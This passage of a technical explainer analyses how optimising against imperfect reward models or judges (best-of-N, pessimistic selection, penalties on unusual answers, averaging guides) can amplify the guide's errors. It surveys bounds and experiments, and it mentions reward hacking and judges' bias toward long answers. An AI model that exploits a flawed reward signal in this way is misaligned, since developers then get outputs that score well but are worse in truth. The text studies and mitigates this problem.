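A similar argument limits how much the guide can overrate the outputs it selects. Let e be the guide's error on an output, meaning its score minus the true quality, and let w be the factor by which steering multiplies that output's probability. The average size of the error on steered outputs equals the average of w·|e| on unsteered ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

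average of w·|e| ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of e²)

The factor w averages 1 over unsteered outputs and never exceeds C, so the average of w² is at most C. Therefore

average error on steered outputs ≤ √C × (root-mean-square error on unsteered outputs)

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the guide's root-mean-square error is 0.1, and C is 16. The guide then overrates the steered outputs by at most √16 × 0.1 = 0.4 on average. If it gives them an average score of 0.9, their true quality averages at least 0.5.

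A guide can reach this limit. Suppose it overrates one sixteenth of the drafts by 0.4, which puts them at the top, and scores the rest correctly. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1, but a system that picks from the top sixteenth delivers only drafts overrated by 0.4. For best-of-16 the limit is lower, because most outputs have a factor w well below 16. The average of w² is N²/(2N − 1), or about 8.3, which gives a limit of 0.29.

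To use this limit, the developer needs people or an exact verifier to score a sample of unsteered outputs. The sample can easily miss rare, large errors. If 1% of all outputs deserve a score of 0 but the guide gives them a 1, and it scores the rest exactly, its root-mean-square error is 0.1. But a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of including none of the misjudged ones, which would make the guide look perfect.

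### When these limits say nothing

A limit on the fault rate is useless if it is above 100%, and many systems reach that point quickly. If an audit shows only that a fault occurs less than 1% of the time, the limit is useful only when the factor C is below 100. But a search that picks from eight candidates at each of ten steps can multiply the probability of a particular answer by 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

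Training on rewards sets no limit on C unless the developer imposes one. Keeping the KL divergence small doesn't limit C, because KL divergence is an average and C is a maximum. Suppose training raises the frequency of some kind of output from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than best-of-4 can produce, but those outputs have become 10,000 times as common.

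A penalty on KL divergence does limit C if the guide's scores have a limited range. With scores from 0 to 1 and a penalty of strength β, the ideal steered distribution has C of at most e^(1/β). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses such a limit to bound how much the average true quality changes when one guide replaces another:

change in quality ≤ σ × (C/β) × (root-mean-square difference between the guides' scores)

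Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among unsteered outputs. If the second guide is a repaired version of the first, this bound limits the quality lost to the repaired error. With σ = 0.3 and a difference of 0.1, the bound is 0.08 when β = 1. When β = 0.25, it is 6.6, which exceeds the quality scale's maximum of 1.

An audit's results also apply only to prompts like the ones it tested. If requests for legal citations make up one in 1,000 audited prompts but one in five of the prompts users send, a fault confined to those requests can be 200 times as common in use as in the audit, even before any steering.

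These limits also help little with blind spots for common faults. If a third of unsteered outputs already contain a fault, a limit of three times that rate allows it in every output, and the audit can't show whether the guide will remove any of these faults.

### Coverage and the cost of more drafts

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how well a system with an imperfect guide can match a better source of answers, which they call the comparator. The result depends on coverage, which measures how much more likely the comparator is than the generator to produce the comparator's answers. If the comparator draws at random from the best 5% of the generator's answers, it is 20 times as likely as the generator to produce each one, so coverage is 20. A low number is good because it means the generator already produces such answers fairly often.

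With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall of best-of-N from the comparator is at most roughly

coverage/N + √N × ε

where ε is the guide's root-mean-square error on unsteered drafts, and constants and logarithms are left out. The first term falls as N grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz limit with C = N, and it grows because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an answer that the guide badly overrates. With ε = 0.1, the second term reaches 1 at 100 drafts.

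Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow with √N. Even with the best N, the shortfall of best-of-N can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while a better method can achieve one proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Any method that only draws answers and looks at the guide's scores will, in some cases, have a shortfall of at least (√coverage × ε) / 4. With coverage of 16 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.1.

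### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the weight

w = (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ

The developer chooses β, and the system sets the threshold λ so that the weights average 1. The weight rises only linearly with the score. This rule maximises the average score minus a penalty that grows with the average of w², which determines how much the guide's errors can affect the result in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. The method is pessimistic in that it allows for the guide being wrong.

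For example, suppose half of the drafts are sound and score 0.6, 49% are poor and score 0.2, and 1% are overrated (wrong, but scored 1.0). With β = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.22. Sound drafts get a weight of 1.9 and overrated drafts get 3.9, so about 96% of delivered answers are sound and 4% are overrated. Best-of-16 would deliver an overrated answer 15% of the time, and best-of-256 would 92% of the time.

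To apply the weights, the system first estimates λ from a batch of drafts. It then goes through the drafts, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and delivers the first one it accepts. For a fixed β, drawing more drafts only brings the output closer to the intended distribution, so performance can't fall below a guaranteed level as N grows. The ideal β depends on coverage and the guide's error, which the developer usually doesn't know.

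Huang and colleagues tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter generator. Three of the four reward models were smaller than the generator, so the experiment tests weak guides. The table shows how much accuracy changed relative to the unsteered generator, first with best-of-8,192 and then with pessimistic selection.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | Mathematics and chemistry exams |
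|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −6% → +1% | +3% → +3% | −6% → −1% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4% → +6% | +15% → +18% | +8% → +14% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12% → +12% | +42% → +41% | +25% → +24% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13% → +12% | +22% → +27% | +16% → +21% |

Best-of-8,192 with OASST, the smallest guide, did worse than no guide on two of the three tasks, and pessimistic selection removed most or all of the damage. With the 3-billion-parameter guide, the two methods performed about the same. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept best-of-N at 8,192 drafts, when fewer might have worked better.

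### Later methods

Sriraman and Block defend best-of-N using the win rate, which is how often a steered answer beats an unsteered one, whereas Huang and colleagues measure average quality. By win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is about as good as any method can be, and InferenceTimePessimism can be far worse than picking from the top 1/M. The win rate seems less suitable for limiting serious faults, because a disastrous answer lowers it no more than one that is slightly worse than the unsteered answer.

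Under their limit, a guide that misorders a share ε of pairs of unsteered drafts misjudges at most C × ε of the comparisons between a steered answer and an unsteered one. For a random pick from the top sixteenth, C is 16, and the pick wins about 97% of comparisons by the guide's scores. If ε is 1%, its true win rate is at least 97% − 16%, or 81%. If ε is 5%, that lower bound falls to 17%, below the 50% the system would get without a guide. Even the best judge in Kohli's tests was wrong on 4.5% of RewardBench pairs, so the bound may often be too loose to help.

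In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of unusual answers because they expect the guide, a reward model, to be least reliable on them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably atypical, and the system subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. In a test on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator and OASST as the guide, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79% and fell to 72% with 512 drafts. With the penalty, it peaked at 83% and fell to 81% with 512 drafts.

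The penalty also worked on unfamiliar prompts, although the small network had been trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy with 512 drafts was 2% with the reward model alone and 11% with the penalty added. It rose to 22% when the system ignored the reward model's score and chose the answer with the smallest penalty, so the guide's score was evidently doing harm. But the penalty favors typical answers, which is also a bias and could work against a correct solution that uses an unusual method. Yu, Wu and Block's proof that the penalty helps covers only a simplified linear case, so in practice the penalty reduces the guide's errors but does not guarantee a limit on them.

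*Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the right amount of pessimism also depends on how the guide's scores are distributed among the drafts. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) covers guides that compare answers in pairs and can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The system picks a draft at random, using probabilities that minimize the advantage of any rival choice. The remaining advantage is at most proportional to the guide's error times a measure of coverage.

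An exact final check, as in the method of Dughmi and colleagues, limits wrong answers much more firmly, because the reward model's errors then only add computation. If higher-scoring drafts are at least as likely to pass the check as lower-scoring ones, the expected computation is at most 154 times the minimum, which is a loose guarantee.

### What a few correct labels buy

When several weak teachers label a student's training data, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each one. Li and Cai show why this can take surprisingly few correct labels. Let s₁ and s₂ be the answers of two students trained by different teachers, and let f be the correct answer. The difference between the students' average squared errors is

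(average of s₁²) − (average of s₂²) − 2 × (average of f·(s₁ − s₂))

Of the three terms, only the third requires correct labels, and only to estimate a single number. In the earlier coin-flip example, s₁ − s₂ is 4u, and that number is 2 in world A and −2 in world B.

With four teachers, at most three such differences are independent, so there are at most three numbers to estimate, whatever the student's size.

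The developer may need even fewer labels if the teachers' training rules are known. If each teacher fitted a known set of features to the truth, the developer can recover from its labels the part of the truth that those features can express, and needs correct labels only for the part that no teacher could express. Li and Cai give each independent difference between students a value from 0 to 1, depending on how much of it lies in that unknown part. The total measures how much of the choice between students is still unresolved. For example, three differences with values of 1, 0.25 and 0 count as 1.25 instead of 3. The number of correct labels needed depends on this total, and Li and Cai prove that in the worst case no method can do substantially better.

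These labels help the developer choose among the teachers, but they don't correct an error that all the teachers share. The weights add up to 1, so if every teacher overrates long answers by one point, every mixture of them does too. Like Li and Cai's other results, this holds only for squared error and a student whose answers depend linearly on its training labels.

### Using several guides

Averaging several guides reduces the errors that are specific to each one. Suppose each guide has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, and half of its mean squared error of 0.01 comes from an error that all the guides share, while the other half is independent. With four guides, the shared half stays at 0.005 and the independent half falls to 0.00125, so the root-mean-square error of the average is about 0.079. For C = 16, the Cauchy–Schwarz limit falls from 0.4 to 0.32, and adding more guides could not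 bring it below 0.28.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* includes a theorem on how quickly steering improves as more reward models are averaged. These could be models from separate training runs, but reward models trained separately on the same preference data can all learn the same bias from it. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones, which suggests that models from different developers also share many errors. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) weights the guides unequally and also finds that diversity among them matters. Adjusting the weights reduced reward hacking on mathematics and on questions about images.

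Disagreement between guides can be more useful than the average of their scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions, using language models to score its answers against rubrics. They tested the trained model on HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator.

| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
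| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Average of the two | 0.307 |
| Average, without answers on which they strongly disagree | 0.347 |

Simply averaging the two judges' scores did worse than using DeepSeek alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most did better than any single judge. The system leaves out an answer by replacing its reward with the group average, so the answer has no effect on training.

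The best result, 0.364, came from a version that also gave more weight to whichever judge's rating was more certain. But GPT-4o-mini was both one of that version's two training judges and the grader of the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. On difficult science questions with known answers, the best version scored 41.2%, barely above the 40.6% for the best single judge.

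This method can miss a bias toward long answers. Before training, the generator's answers averaged 1,610 characters. After training with a single judge, they averaged between 3,016 and 4,742 characters, depending on which of the four judges was used, among those whose effect on length Liu, Harrington and colleagues report. The rubrics may also have encouraged longer answers, so the judges' bias isn't necessarily the whole cause. But if two judges both overrate long answers, they will agree about them, and dropping disagreements will leave those answers in. A direct penalty on length worked much better. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the HealthBench score rose slightly. But a developer can use such a penalty only for a bias that someone has already identified.

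The table shows what each method assumes and what it leaves without a limit.

| Method | Main assumption | What it leaves unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on C plus an audit | Users' prompts resemble the audited ones, and reviewers recognise the fault | Faults that are already common, and faults that reviewers miss |
| Cauchy–Schwarz limit | The developer has a good estimate of the guide's error on unsteered outputs | How often any particular fault appears |
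| Pessimistic selection | The guide is fairly accurate on unsteered drafts, and β suits its error | Faults the generator already makes and the guide overlooks |
| Penalty on unusual answers | The guide's worst errors are on unusual answers | Biases among typical answers |
| Exact final check | The verifier makes no mistakes | Biases of style among correct answers |
| Correct labels for weighting teachers | Squared error and a linear student | Errors that all the teachers share |
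| Average of several guides | The guides' errors are largely independent | Errors that the guides share |
| Dropping answers on which guides disagree | Disagreement is a sign of error | Errors on which the guides agree |
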